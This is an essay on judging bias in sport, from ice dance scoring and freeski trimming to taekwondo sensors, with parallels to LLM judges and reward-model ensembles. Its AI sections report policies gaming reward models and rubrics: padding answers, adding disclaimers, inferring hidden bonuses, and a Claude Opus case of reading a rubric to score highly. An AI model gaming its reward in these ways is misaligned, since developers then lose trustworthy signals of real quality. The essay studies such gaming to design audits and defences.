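Ice dance is a skating event for couples, who perform a rhythm dance and then a longer free dance. At the 2026 Olympics, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates by 1.43 points. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, gave the French couple 137.45 in the free dance and the Americans 129.74, a gap of 7.71. The panel's official free dance scores were 0.97 apart.

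Two days later the ISU defended the judging (Reuters, *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash*, 2026). It said that judges' scores normally vary, that it has ways to limit the effect, and that it had "full confidence in the scores given" (Newsday, 2026).

One of those safeguards is the trimmed mean, which the ISU applies separately to each element and component, so a judge whose total is extreme doesn't lose all her marks. In the ISU's record of the free dance, the first judge's marks add up to the totals reported for Dabouis. She was never alone in giving the Americans the lowest grade for an element, but she tied for the lowest on seven of their nine elements. When two judges tie for the lowest grade, officials discard only one of the two grades and the other still counts. Trimming works well against a single extreme grade, but poorly against a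 judge with a slight, consistent bias across nearly all her marks.

Her score for the French couple was not unusual for a compatriot, at about 2.7 points above the average of the other eight judges, less than the 3.34 that Akabas found across the long programmes. Her score for the Americans was unusual, at about 5.2 points below the others' average. She also scored the Canadians, who won bronze, about 5.2 points below their official result. These scores could mean that she marked down the French couple's rivals, which gymnastics judges don't seem to do, or that she much preferred the French couple's skating.

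Her earlier marks fit either explanation. Newsday reported that at the Grand Prix Final two months before, she scored the Americans only narrowly ahead of the French couple in the free dance, although the French had two deductions and a bad fall.

Newsday also reported that the Americans would have won if Dabouis's score had been removed. That is probably right if his scores are removed from both dances. The ISU's record of the rhythm dance identifies judges only by number, but Dabouis was probably the fifth judge, who favoured the French couple by about 5.7 points, far more than any other judge did. The table shows the result when the published marks are combined in other ways.

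| Rule | Winner and margin |
|---|---|
| Official: drop the highest and lowest mark for each element and component | France by 1.43 |
| Keep all nine marks | France by about 1.0 |
| Drop each couple's highest and lowest total in each dance | France by about 1.0 |
| Drop the two highest and two lowest marks for each element and component | France by about 0.8 |
| Use the median mark for each element and component | United States by about 1.3 |
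| Official rule, without Dabouis's marks in the free dance | France by about 0.4 |
| Official rule, without her probable marks in the rhythm dance either | United States by about 0.5 |

Discarding extreme marks increased the French couple's margin, because it also removed some very low marks for them. One judge gave them a 0 for their twizzles (fast travelling turns on one foot) in the free dance, when the others gave between 2 and 4.

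Using the median reverses the result, but when judges grade in whole numbers, one judge changing a mark can move the median by a full grade. Such a change could have lowered the Americans' median on six of their fourteen elements. In the free dance, only five of the nine judges had the Americans ahead, one of them by just 0.02.

More than half of the final margin came from a decision by the technical panel, not from the judges' marks. In the rhythm dance, the panel credited the French couple with a more difficult version of one step sequence, which gave them an extra 0.75 points of base value. Discarding extreme marks can't correct a mistake by the panel, because it makes a single decision.

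### Did trimming make freeski judges fairer?

Trimming might also change how judges behave. A judge who wants to look impartial may avoid giving a mark that officials will visibly strike out, but one who cares more about helping a compatriot can still raise the result a little by giving the highest mark. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, investigated which motive is stronger by studying a sport that changed its trimming rule.

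In freeski halfpipe, athletes perform tricks on skis in a large channel of snow, and each judge gives the whole run a mark out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges marked each run and all five marks counted. The sport then moved to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began discarding the highest and lowest marks. The official results still show the discarded marks, crossed out.

Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. They compared marks from judges of the athlete's own country with the other judges' marks for the same run, adjusting for how strict each judge was in each season.

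| | Estimate | Standard error or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| National bias before trimming | 0.365 points | Standard error 0.119 |
| National bias after trimming | 0.125 points | p = 0.319 |
| Change | −0.240 points | Standard error 0.168 |

The bias fell by about two-thirds, but the fall is not statistically significant. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.57 points to a rise of 0.09. Krumer and colleagues emphasise that the bias was statistically significant before the change and generally not afterwards. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one estimate can be significant and another not, even when the two are similar.

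Before the change, judges on five-member panels also gave a compatriot the panel's highest mark 28.1% of the time for men and 27.9% for women, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. Afterwards, on six-member panels, they did so 19.4% of the time for men and 21.2% for women, compared with 16.7% for an unbiased judge. As a percentage of the unbiased rate, the excess fell from 41% to 16% for men and from 39% to 27% for women. The women's figure was still significantly above the unbiased rate.

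The bias fell by different amounts in different subgroups. In men's finals it fell from 0.635 to 0.105, a statistically significant change. In women's finals it barely changed, from 0.477 to 0.468. Krumer and colleagues suggest that women's runs leave more room for subjective judgement, though they couldn't test this. With so many subgroups, one or two striking results could also be due to chance.

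A larger panel could reduce the measured bias even if no judge behaved differently, because a new judge might happen to agree with the compatriot judge. Krumer and colleagues calculate that this could explain a fall of at most 20%, but they found a fall of 66%.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. The data cover 29 judges before the change and 38 after it, but only 12 people judged in both periods, so the later judges may have been less biased to begin with. From the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert also warned the head judge when marks were far apart, which could have discouraged favouritism without any trimming. Snowboard halfpipe would make a useful comparison because it has always discarded extreme marks. If its judges' bias fell by as much over the same years, trimming would be an unlikely cause.

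Laboratory experiments give the idea some support. Krumer and colleagues cite one in which more people voted honestly when the median decided the outcome than when the mean did. In another, people always misreported their preferences, but by less as trimming increased. Participants in both experiments were dividing money between projects, which differs from marking an athlete.

Freeski judges probably became less biased, but it isn't clear that discarding extreme marks was the reason. On average, the bias had a modest effect on scores. When all five marks counted, a bias of 0.365 points from one judge raised a run's score by about 0.07 points out of 100.

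### Panels of AI judges

A developer can average the scores of several LLM judges or reward models, a combination known as an ensemble. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each of n judges has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then:

variance of the average's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first, which doesn't contain n. If nine judges each have a typical error of 0.15, the typical error of their average is 0.05 when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) but 0.092 when ρ is 0.3. With that correlation, even a hundred judges would reduce it only to 0.083, and nine are about as accurate as 2.6 independent judges.

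Studies from 2026 suggest that language models share some errors. The three models in *BayesJudge* shared a preference for the second summary, so a panel of them would tend to have it too. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines*, three of the five judges preferred padded answers. Reward models can also share errors because they learn from the same human choices. If hurried raters approved of wrong but convincing answers, five reward models trained on their verdicts will all tend to score such answers highly.

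The padding study can illustrate how the rule for combining scores matters. Suppose five judges give an original answer the same score. When the answer is padded, three raise their scores by 0.44, 0.34 and 0.24, one makes no change, and one lowers the score by 0.05. These exact values are invented but consistent with the study's results.

| Combining rule | Change in score from padding |
|---|---|
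| Mean | +0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.19 |
| Median | +0.24 |
| Minimum | −0.05 |

A median protects against a biased minority, but here the majority is biased, and the median rewards padding more than the mean does. Taking the lowest score from any judge removes the reward for padding, but the strictest judge then determines the score. If that judge dislikes long answers even when the detail is useful, the policy will learn to leave it out.

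The minimum is also noisier. If nine judges make independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard deviation of the error is 0.05 for the mean, about 0.06 for the median and about 0.09 for the minimum. This extra noise can slow training even when no judge is biased.

When only one judge is flawed, trimming has an advantage over adding judges. Suppose one judge in a panel of nine gives a bonus of 0.2 for self-praise. Averaging reduces the bonus to about 0.02, but GRPO can scale it back up. If the other eight judges give every response the same score, a trimmed mean removes the bonus completely. In practice their scores will vary a little, so some of the bonus may remain, as in the gymnastics example.

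Developers therefore gain more from judges that fail in different ways than from many similar ones. Using judges from different companies is a sensible start. Disagreement between them can also be useful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts on science answers. Averaging those verdicts would produce something close to a tie, but a developer who saw them separately would know to have a scientist check some of the answers.

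Different companies' models can share an error if the developer gives them the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues' three reference judges, for example, all used the correctness scale that disadvantaged long answers. Adding a fourth company's model wouldn't have removed that disadvantage, just as a tenth skating judge wouldn't correct a jump's value in the ISU's code.

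## Does it help to conceal judges' identities, or to monitor them?

Discarding extreme marks does little to stop judges who have agreed on a result in advance. Five of the nine judges allegedly made such an agreement in the pairs figure skating event at the 2002 Winter Olympics. They placed a Russian pair ahead of Jamie Salé and David Pelletier of Canada, although most observers thought the Canadians had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dance, but she later retracted this. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a second gold medal.

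Under the 6.0 system, a pair won the event if five of the nine judges ranked it first, even if the other four ranked it last. The ISU responded with the itemised scoring described earlier. More controversially, it also stopped publishing which judge had given which mark, starting in the 2002–03 season.

### Could secrecy break up a deal?

Judges who trade votes need to know that their partners kept the deal. If the score sheet shows names, a judge can check the same evening. If it shows only the marks, her partner can promise a vote, mark honestly and blame someone else. A federation also can't easily punish a judge for a mark it can't trace to her. People defend the secret ballot in elections on similar grounds.

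Concealing judges' identities prevents anyone outside the International Skating Union (ISU) from checking the judges. A journalist can't test whether a judge favours skaters from the judge's own country without knowing which marks that judge gave.

The ISU also began dropping some marks at random, for example three out of twelve, so that conspiring judges couldn't be sure their votes would count. This makes a majority bloc less certain to win, but it also gives blocs without a majority a chance. Suppose a majority of nine votes, drawn at random from a panel of twelve, decides the result. A bloc of seven judges, which would always win if all twelve votes counted, wins 84% of the time. A bloc of six wins 50% of the time, and a bloc of five 16%.

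Excluding some judges' marks can change the result even when the panel is honest. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2012) cites the pairs event at the 2006 World Figure Skating Championships, where the silver and bronze medallists would have swapped places if every judge's marks had been eligible to count.

### Measuring bias without names

Anonymity prevented researchers from comparing a judge's marks for her compatriots with her colleagues' marks. Zitzewitz, whose paper came out in a journal in 2014, found another way. He compared the scores that the same skater received with and without a judge from her country on the panel:

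score = b × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel, otherwise 0) + skater's usual level + generosity of that round + error

The number b is the compatriot effect. It includes extra marks from the compatriot judge and any from other judges, so it covers both national bias and vote trading. Zitzewitz also adjusted for competing at home, because skaters may perform better there and host countries get more places on the panels.

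| Seasons | System | Events | Compatriot effect (standard error) | Effect relative to the spread between skaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–02 | 6.0, judges named | 16 | 0.053 points (0.043) | 0.043 standard deviations |
| 2002–04 | 6.0, judges anonymous | 23 | 0.064 points (0.035) | 0.052 standard deviations |
| 2003–09 | Itemised points, judges anonymous | 107 | 0.612 points (0.215) | 0.051 standard deviations |

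The effect was about 20% (0.011 points) larger after the ISU hid the judges' names, but the rise was not statistically significant. Its standard error is roughly 0.055 points if the two samples are independent, so the data are compatible with the advantage either disappearing or tripling under secrecy. In an article for general readers, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, Zitzewitz (2014) took the 20% as a sign that transparency works better. The figures better support his paper's more cautious conclusion that there is little evidence secrecy achieved its aim.

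As judging became secret, the average panel also grew from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have reduced any one judge's influence. If so, the comparison makes secrecy look slightly better than it was.

The evidence that bias survived is clearer in the third period. Skaters with a compatriot on the panel got higher grades of execution and higher component marks, but the base value of their programmes hardly changed. They apparently skated the same programmes and received more credit for them. Each compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event also added 0.094 points to the sum of a skater's grades and unweighted component marks, compared with 0.390 for a compatriot on the skater's own panel. Vote trading can explain the 0.094 more easily than a shared taste for a national style can, because those judges never marked the skater. The deal alleged in 2002 also involved two disciplines.

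### Why the names came back

In 2014 the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending anonymity. The ISU's congress rejected the proposal although most votes were in favour, according to Around the Rings' *ISU Upholds Election Changes* (2021). Two years later the next congress approved the change. Associated Press' *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* reported that members wanted more transparency, while the outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, feared that the collusion of 2002 would return.

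Without the 2016 vote to end anonymous judging, nobody outside the ISU could have identified the marks Jezabel Dabouis gave at the 2026 Olympics or calculated how much judges there favoured skaters from their own countries. Those calculations can't show whether bias rose or fell after 2016, because there are no comparable figures for the anonymous years.

The ISU had promised to watch for bias itself while the names were hidden. Zitzewitz argues that an organisation with sole access to the evidence may ignore what embarrasses it, whereas outside analysts can correct one another. The ISU's conduct gives this some support. It removed judges' identities from some score sheets it had already published, including those from the 2002 Olympics. This couldn't prevent deals that had already happened, but it did make them harder to study. Zitzewitz would like the ISU to publish all its marks as a single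 dataset. That would save outsiders a lot of work but wouldn't help conspirators, who need to look up only a few marks.

John Emerson, a Yale statistician who studied the random draw, preferred an external review board. He told Science News, in *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, that it "couldn't be worse than our current situation".

### Judges who try to agree

Federations also monitor judges by measuring how far their marks are from the rest of the panel's. The ISU uses software to find unusual marks, and a commission then decides whether there was a good reason for them. Repeated errors can lead to a sanction.

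New Zealand's skating association publishes a simple version of such a test. Under NZIFSA (2025), a component mark more than 1.0 point from the panel's average is "of concern", and the referee reviews it. In its example, a judge who gives 4.00 when the average is 5.75 has a deviation of 1.75.

A limit of this kind catches extreme marks more easily than consistent favouritism. A judge could give a compatriot 0.75 too much for each of the three components without exceeding the limit. In the senior women's free skate, the judge's own marks would then favour the skater by 6.0 points. The ISU can still find a judge's marks biased when they all fall within its permitted range, according to a ruling quoted in the Golden Skate thread *Scoring bias at the national level*.

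Monitoring judges by how closely their marks agree can also change how honest judges mark. Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, argues that skating judges avoid unusual marks because the ISU later assesses them by how well they match their colleagues. The published version, *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007), uses marks from the World Championships between 2001 and 2003. It concludes that judges adjust their marks to reach a certain level of agreement, so agreement may be a poor measure of whether judging is good.

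Judges conform most easily when they can see one another's marks. Boen and colleagues found that gymnastics judges who saw the other judges' marks moved their own towards them, as Mercier and Heiniger report. The sport's 2009 Code of Points no longer lets judges see their colleagues' scores, according to *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent*.

A judge who can't see the other marks can still guess them, and the performer's reputation is an obvious guide. In the earlier example of a Bayesian judge, the best estimate gave a weight of w = 0.8 to what she saw and 0.2 to what she expected. Suppose she now also wants to match the average of the other judges. Let r be the importance of matching them, from 0 (she cares only about accuracy) to 1 (she cares only about agreement). If every judge on the panel reasons in the same way, then:

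weight on what she saw = w(1 − r) / (1 − wr)

With r = 0.5, this weight falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The random differences between judges shrink from 0.12 points to 0.10, so a federation that measured only agreement would record an improvement. But with nine judges, the typical error of the panel's average rises from 0.07 to 0.11, because all nine rely more heavily on the same reputation.

### How gymnastics assesses its judges

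The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) tries to measure accuracy more directly. After major competitions, outside panels and video reviews produce control scores, which estimate what a routine deserved. A control score can show that one judge was right and the rest of the panel wrong.

The federation's Judge Evaluation Program, which dates from 2006, also allows for the fact that some performances are harder to judge. Mercier and Heiniger, who designed its current statistics, score each mark like this:

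marking score = (judge's mark − control score) / typical judging error

The typical error depends on the apparatus and the quality of the routine. If it is 0.3 for a poor parallel bars routine and 0.1 for an excellent vault, a judge who is 0.3 too generous on both gets a marking score of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. The programme combines a judge's marking scores into an overall figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A perfect judge would get 0, and one who always made the typical error would get 1.

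To find suspicious marks, the programme compares each judge with her own record. It flags a mark that differs from the control score by more than twice the typical error multiplied by the judge's overall figure, but never one that differs by 0.1 or less. If the typical error is 0.15, a careful judge with an overall figure of 0.6 is flagged when her mark is more than 0.18 from the control score, and an erratic judge with a figure of 1.4 when hers is more than 0.42 away. An erratic judge therefore has more room than an accurate one to help a compatriot unnoticed, but her poor record should keep her away from the most important competitions, because the FIG uses the results to choose judges.

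In practice the programme still depends partly on agreement among judges. The FIG doesn't produce accurate control scores for every routine, so Mercier and Heiniger built their model on the median of all the available marks, including any later reviews. A judge who alone notices a fault can therefore look inaccurate. The people who produce control scores may also know who the judges were and what marks they gave, which could influence the control scores.

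The programme did expose one mistaken assumption, that "reference judges" selected by hand by the FIG were more accurate than ordinary judges. If the reference judges' average differed enough from the panel's and they agreed with each other, the execution score became the mean of the two results. Mercier and Heiniger found that reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary judges in any discipline, and were worse in some. The comparison may be a little unfair to them, because accuracy was measured against a median, so a reference judge who corrected a mistake shared by the panel would also look inaccurate. But it gave no reason to let two judges count as much as five, and Mercier and Heiniger advised the FIG to stop giving reference judges this extra power.

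### New officials and possible appeals in skating

In July the ISU appointed Emilie Billow as its first Head of Officials for figure skating, responsible for training and evaluating officials and appointing them to ISU events (ISU, 2026). If the ISU uses the role to choose individual judges on their records, federations will have less power to reward loyal judges, and skating will move closer to ski jumping's system. However, Billow works for the organisation whose events she staffs, so Zitzewitz's argument for outside scrutiny still applies.

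The ISU is also considering whether to let skaters challenge their marks, which they can't do now. In October 2026 Leena Laaksonen, who chairs its technical committee for singles and pairs, said that some people had suggested this in internal discussions. She said the ISU needed to consult more widely and work out how a challenge would operate, according to Lenta.ru's Russian news report *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026).

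Appeals would work better for some marks than others. Video review can settle whether a jump was short of rotation, but not whether a programme deserved 9.00 or 9.25 for composition. Skaters would also appeal only against marks that seemed too low. If officials corrected only those, scores would rise overall, and the skaters with the most persistent coaches would gain the most. Letting rivals challenge a mark would correct errors in both directions, but it would lead to many more disputes.

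### Auditing reward models

No federation can drop a reward model or LLM judge for an honest mark, and these models have no favours to collect at the next event. Concealing which model gave which score therefore does little to prevent deals.

Drawing judges at random doesn't remove a bias either. If only one LLM judge on a panel gives a bonus for self-praise, picking a judge at random for each response gives the same average bonus as averaging the whole panel's scores. A conspirator in skating might give up a deal that works only some of the time, but training pushes a policy towards whatever raises its average reward, so the random draw mainly adds noise.

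Audits carry over better to model training. Mahmoud and colleagues used reference judges to find the weak verifier's mistakes in their rubric experiments, and Goel and colleagues used them to tell when to stop trusting further training. The training reward revealed neither problem.

Those experiments also resemble the FIG's experience with reference judges. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared verdicts with those of medical experts, the strong training verifier did about as well as each member of the reference panel. The panel was still useful because the policy hadn't trained against it. An independent auditor can therefore be useful even if they are no more skilled than the judge.

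A developer can lose some of that independence by using the audit to choose between models. Suppose ten versions of a policy are equally good, and each one's audit score has a random error of 0.02. The version with the highest score will look about 0.03 better than it is, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Scoring a fresh sample of responses corrects for this random error, but only a different auditor can correct for a bias in the original auditor.

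Audits also need a large enough sample. If a fault appears in 1% of a policy's responses, the developer has to sample about 300 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one example, and the auditor then has to notice it.

A policy should probably not be able to appeal its own scores. Like a skater, it would have a reason to appeal only when it might gain, and training could make its appeals more persuasive without making them more accurate. The developer can instead send a random sample of scores for review, including generous ones, along with cases where two judges disagree.

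### Raters and developers have something to lose

People paid to compare responses are in much the same position as skating judges. If a company decides which raters to keep by how often they agree with their colleagues, raters have a reason to pick the response they expect others to pick.

Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how this could penalise a careful rater. After the policy was trained against a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, raters accepted its wrong answers 65% of the time. A rater who checked the passage and rejected such an answer would have agreed with a randomly chosen colleague only 35% of the time, compared with 65% for one who accepted it. A company that dismissed the raters who disagreed most with their colleagues would tend to lose the careful ones.

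Agreement between raters also depends on how close the two responses are in quality, just as agreement between gymnastics judges depends on the apparatus. Under the preference formula used to train reward models, two independent raters agree 50% of the time when the responses are equally good, 61% when they are one point apart, and 79% when they are two points apart. A fixed target of 75% would penalise raters who got the hardest comparisons. A company could follow the Judge Evaluation Program and compare each rater's agreement rate with the rate expected for the pairs that rater saw.

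When the right answer is known, a company can do better by mixing in questions that experts have already checked and scoring raters on those. Wen and colleagues paid their raters more for correct verdicts, which gave them no reason to guess what others thought. Matters of taste may have no correct verdict, and disagreement can help show what different people want.

AI developers also have an interest in the results, and they usually choose the judges that measure their progress, much as national federations choose skating judges. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges disagreed so completely about science answers that a developer could have reported success or failure from the same responses. Publishing each judge's verdicts, with the responses, would let outsiders notice such disagreements. The case for naming the judges is stronger here than in skating, because there are no deals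 between them for secrecy to disrupt.

### Hiding the scoring rule from the policy

A developer can also hide the rubric from the policy, whereas sports publish their codes so that athletes know what to practise. Hiding the rubric makes exploitation harder, because the policy can't do what Claude Opus did in *ImpossibleRubrics* and work out a high-scoring answer just by reading the rubric.

But a policy can gradually infer a hidden rubric's criteria from the rewards it receives. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy still learnt to add facts and disclaimers, and Wang and colleagues' policies found six of the eight planted bonuses. Secrecy gives more protection against exploits that the policy would rarely try by chance.

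A developer can hide a rubric from the policy without hiding it from people. Outside researchers who read it may notice that nearly all the points reward including something, which is hard to see from the scores alone. A published rubric could end up in the training text of later models, so the developer might show it to auditors first and publish it after it is retired.

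## Do sensors, AI judges and repeated rule changes stop the gaming?

However carefully a federation chooses and audits its judges, people still decide what they saw. Two Olympic combat sports tried to reduce how much judges had to decide. From 1992 to 2012, amateur boxing had judges press a button for every scoring punch. Taekwondo put sensors in fighters' protective gear and still uses them.

### Counting punches

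The International Boxing Association (AIBA) began scoring bouts by counting punches after the 1988 Olympics, where Roy Jones Jr of the United States lost a decision that few observers could explain. *Introduction of New AIBA Scoring System*, a memo by Raja, the secretary general of India's boxing federation, sets out the rule. A scoring blow had to land unblocked, with the knuckle part of a closed glove, on the front or sides of the head or body above the belt. Five judges each pressed a button when they saw a scoring blow, and the computer gave a point only if three of them pressed within one second.

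This rule magnified the advantage of punches that were easier to see. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of registering a clean shot to the head in time, but only a 30% chance for a short punch to the body. If the judges press independently, at least three of the five will register the head shot 99% of the time and the body shot 16% of the time. The head shot is therefore about six times as likely to score, although each judge is only three times as likely to register it.

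Boxers adapted to the scoring machines by throwing a lot of punches at the head, according to an Associated Press report that Dawn published in March 2013. A punch that made an opponent's neck snap back was the most likely to be counted. Charles Butler, who chaired AIBA's medical commission, said that boxers got no points for body shots and perhaps one for a whole combination. A hard punch earned no more than a light one. Knockouts fell from 6.4% of bouts to 2.1% after the machines were introduced.

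The one-second rule could give the win to the wrong boxer. Raja mentions bouts where all five judges counted more punches for one boxer, but the computer gave the win to the other. Suppose Red lands 15 fast punches and exactly two judges register each one in time, spread evenly so that each judge credits Red with six. Blue lands four slow, obvious punches that every judge registers. Every judge has Red ahead by 6 to 4, but the computer has Blue ahead by 4 to 0.

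AIBA dropped the one-second rule in March 2011. From then on, a judge could press once for each punch in a combination, and the computer averaged the three judges' counts that were closest together. If several sets of three were equally close, it discarded the highest and lowest counts, so counts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 produced a 6. But counts can be close together and still wrong. If three judges with a poor view counted 3, 3 and 4, and two with a good view counted 7 and 9, the boxer scored about 3.

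AIBA's president, Ching-Kuo Wu, called the new version of computerised scoring "impossible to manipulate" but planned to abolish it after that summer's Olympics, according to Stabroek News' *Boxing to scrap computerised scoring after London* (2012). He wanted amateur boxing to look more like professional boxing, so AIBA's reasons for dropping the system were partly commercial.

### Boxing after the count

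Since 2013, each judge in amateur boxing has given the winner of a round 10 points and the loser 9 or fewer. *Human behaviours associated with dominance in elite amateur boxing bouts* (Dunn, Humberstone and colleagues, 2017) lists four criteria: the number of quality blows, technical and tactical superiority, competitiveness, and keeping to the rules.

*Comparison of amateur boxing before and after the 2013 rules change* (2018) compared video of 29 Olympic bouts before the change with 50 World Championship bouts after it. After the change, boxers moved their feet 20% more and defended more often. They threw fewer punches to the body, although Butler's account suggests they should have thrown more.

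The paper also reports fewer punches overall, but that finding is doubtful. *The activity profile of elite male amateur boxing* gives about 20 punches a minute before the change, and *The activity profile of elite male amateur boxing after the 2013 rule changes* gives about 21 after it, apparently from the same bouts. The rise in defensive movements, from 2.5 a minute to 3.6, is clearer, but it may not be due to the scoring change. AIBA removed men's head guards in the same year, which gave boxers another reason to avoid being hit.

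Winning now seems to depend more on accuracy than on volume. Dunn and colleagues studied 26 boxers at the 2015 Australian championships and found that winners landed about 33% of their punches in the first two rounds and losers about 23%, while both threw about the same number. A larger study of 108 international bouts, *Technical-tactical indicators associated with winning in elite amateur boxing* (Chen, Shapie and Chen, 2026), found a smaller gap, 30.4% against 26.8%. Winners also landed more counterattacks and controlled the centre of the ring for longer. These are closer to a coach's idea of good boxing than a count of head shots.

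Bringing back judgement also meant relying on judges again. An independent investigation led by Richard McLaren found serious integrity problems in Olympic boxing's officiating, including at the 2016 Games. Boxing has since changed its governing body and how it selects judges. *Consistency of Judging Under the World Boxing 10-Point Must Scoring System* (Munda, Kuvačić and colleagues, 2026) analysed 94 men's bouts at the 2025 World Championships. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.62 to 0.69 for one judge's scores and 0.89 to 0.92 for the average of five judges' scores. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy.

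Under the new system, judges scored 98.2% of rounds 10–9, so a narrow round and a clear one usually count the same. A boxer who edges the first two rounds can lose the third badly and still usually win 29–28, so there is little reason to take risks in the third.

### Kicks made for a sensor

Taekwondo judges used to give a point when a kick visibly shook the opponent ("trembling shock"). World Taekwondo's *'Tech-wondo' shows off its innovations at Rio 2016 Olympic Games test event* acknowledges that the sport risked losing its Olympic place after disputes over refereeing at the 2008 Olympics. AFP's *Taiwan taekwondo fighter disqualified over 'sensor' socks* (2010) reports that the 2009 World Championships were the first major tournament to require electronic sensors in the body armour and socks. Fighters had to learn movements that brought the two sets of sensors together. The disqualification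 in AFP's headline shows that officials now had to police the equipment as well as the judging.

Taekwondo's sensor system gives a point to any kick that exceeds a set force, and kicking harder earns nothing extra, so fighters do best with the quickest kick that is just hard enough to score. Asia Times' *Has technology destroyed taekwondo* (2019) describes how flicks with the front foot replaced powerful kicks from the back leg. In the "monkey kick", which appeared in no textbook, a fighter lifts a leg and taps the opponent's body protector with the side of the foot. Critics call the resulting style "foot fencing". The federation later banned some of these kicks. The rules published by the Government of Ontario penalise hitting the body sensor with the side or bottom of the foot in a clinch.

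Cho, Eom and Jang (2020), in *Comparison of Patterns of Skill Actions between Analog and Electronic Protectors*, recorded nearly 5,000 kicks at two university championships, one in 2011 without sensors and one in 2012 with them. At that time only the body protector had sensors, and judges still scored kicks to the head.

| Share of all kicks | Without sensors | With sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Roundhouse kicks to the body | About 56% | 45% |
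| Pushing kicks to the body | About 11% | 19% |
| Turning kicks to the body | About 14% | 9% |
| Kicks to the head | 10% | 20% |
| Kicks of any kind that scored | 32% | 9.5% |

Straight pushing kicks became more common and turning kicks less common, as critics of the sensors would expect. Head kicks rose from 6.5% to 33.5% among lighter fighters but fell from 13.3% to 1.4% among heavier ones. The lighter fighters may have moved to the head because people still judged kicks there, while heavier fighters may find it easier to trigger a body sensor. The first event was a Korean championship and the second an international one, so some of these differences may come from the fighters rather than the equipment.

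Gary Hall, performance director of the British team, gave Asia Times another reason for the decline in spectacular kicks. He said that in the 1980s and 1990s, professional Koreans often fought amateurs and could land spinning kicks that a well-trained opponent would avoid.

Coaches and officials who disagreed about the style still told Asia Times that the sensors had made the sport fairer. Some independent evidence supports this. Researchers had reported that fighters in red won more often than fighters in blue at the 2004 Olympics. According to *The Relationship between the Color of Electronic Protectors and the Outcome*, later studies of international events with sensors found fairer results. Fighters don't choose their colour, so they couldn't exploit a preference for red. The sensors seem to have reduced that bias but introduced another that every fighter could exploit.

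### AI-assisted judging

Gymnastics uses machine measurement more cautiously. Fujitsu developed a Judging Support System with the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG). The FIG first used it officially at the 2019 World Championships and extended it to every apparatus at the 2023 championships. Cameras track the gymnast's body, and software calculates the joint angles and matches each movement to an element in the Code of Points. Judges still give the marks, and officials consult the system when a team challenges a score or the judges' marks are far apart.

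At the X Games in January 2025, an AI system scored whole snowboarding runs in the superpipe, but its scores didn't count towards the results. In figure skating, the technical panel still decides whether a jump is short of rotation.

Agreement with a panel is a poor test of an AI judge, just as it is of a human judge. An AI judge trained on past marks would probably learn the panel judges' preferences for certain styles or countries along with their knowledge of the sport.

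Precise measurement can also make a rule easier to exploit. Suppose a code deducts 0.1 when a gymnast's body is up to 15 degrees out of line and 0.3 beyond that. No judge can reliably tell 14 degrees from 16, so a gymnast aims for about 5 to be safe. If a machine measures to the nearest degree, she can aim for 12 and spend the training time she saves on other skills. This does less harm than the monkey kick in taekwondo, because a body 12 degrees out of line is still close to the straight position the code is meant to reward, whereas a light tap on a sensor is far from a powerful kick.

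### How often should the rules change?

Taekwondo's federation responded to the new style by repeatedly revising the rules. *From cumulative points to the 'Best of Three' system* (Almeida, Aedo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) counts seven changes in a decade. The federation moved fights to an octagonal area, raised the points for difficult kicks and penalised fighters who retreated or refused to engage. Penalties rose by 35% after 2017. Penalising passive fighting had begun to slow the fights down, and in January 2026 *WT Kyorugi Updates* (2026) reminded referees to give penalties only when absolutely necessary, to keep the action going.

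The same update raised a turning kick to the head from five points to six, while a plain head kick is worth three. Leaving aside the risk of a counterattack, a fighter used to have to land the turning kick 60% as often as the plain one to score as many points per attempt, and now has to land it only 50% as often. That should encourage turning kicks, but whatever values the federation chooses, some kicks will be better choices than others.

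The FIG revises its code every four years, after each Summer Olympics. A fixed cycle gives gymnasts time to learn new elements, and lets coaches plan for the next Games without worrying that a routine will lose its value. It also gives them longer to exploit a mistake in the code. If coaches find a loophole six months after a new code takes effect, and the federation repairs it only at the next revision, they can use it for three and a half years of a four-year cycle (88% of the time), compared with six months of a one-year cycle (50%).

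Revising the rules more often can also discourage real skill more than it discourages easy tricks, unless each revision is aimed at the tricks. An element that takes two years to learn may be worth starting under a four-year code, but not under one that could change next season. A trick that takes a week to learn, such as jumping with an arm above the head, is worth learning under either.

Federations can limit this problem by changing a few values each year and keeping the structure the same, as the ISU does with its Scale of Values. They can also fix dangerous or obvious faults immediately and leave other changes until the end of the cycle. Boxing's federation did neither in 2011, when it introduced a new scoring system a little over a year before an Olympics and replaced it soon afterwards.

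### Scoring a random part of the rubric

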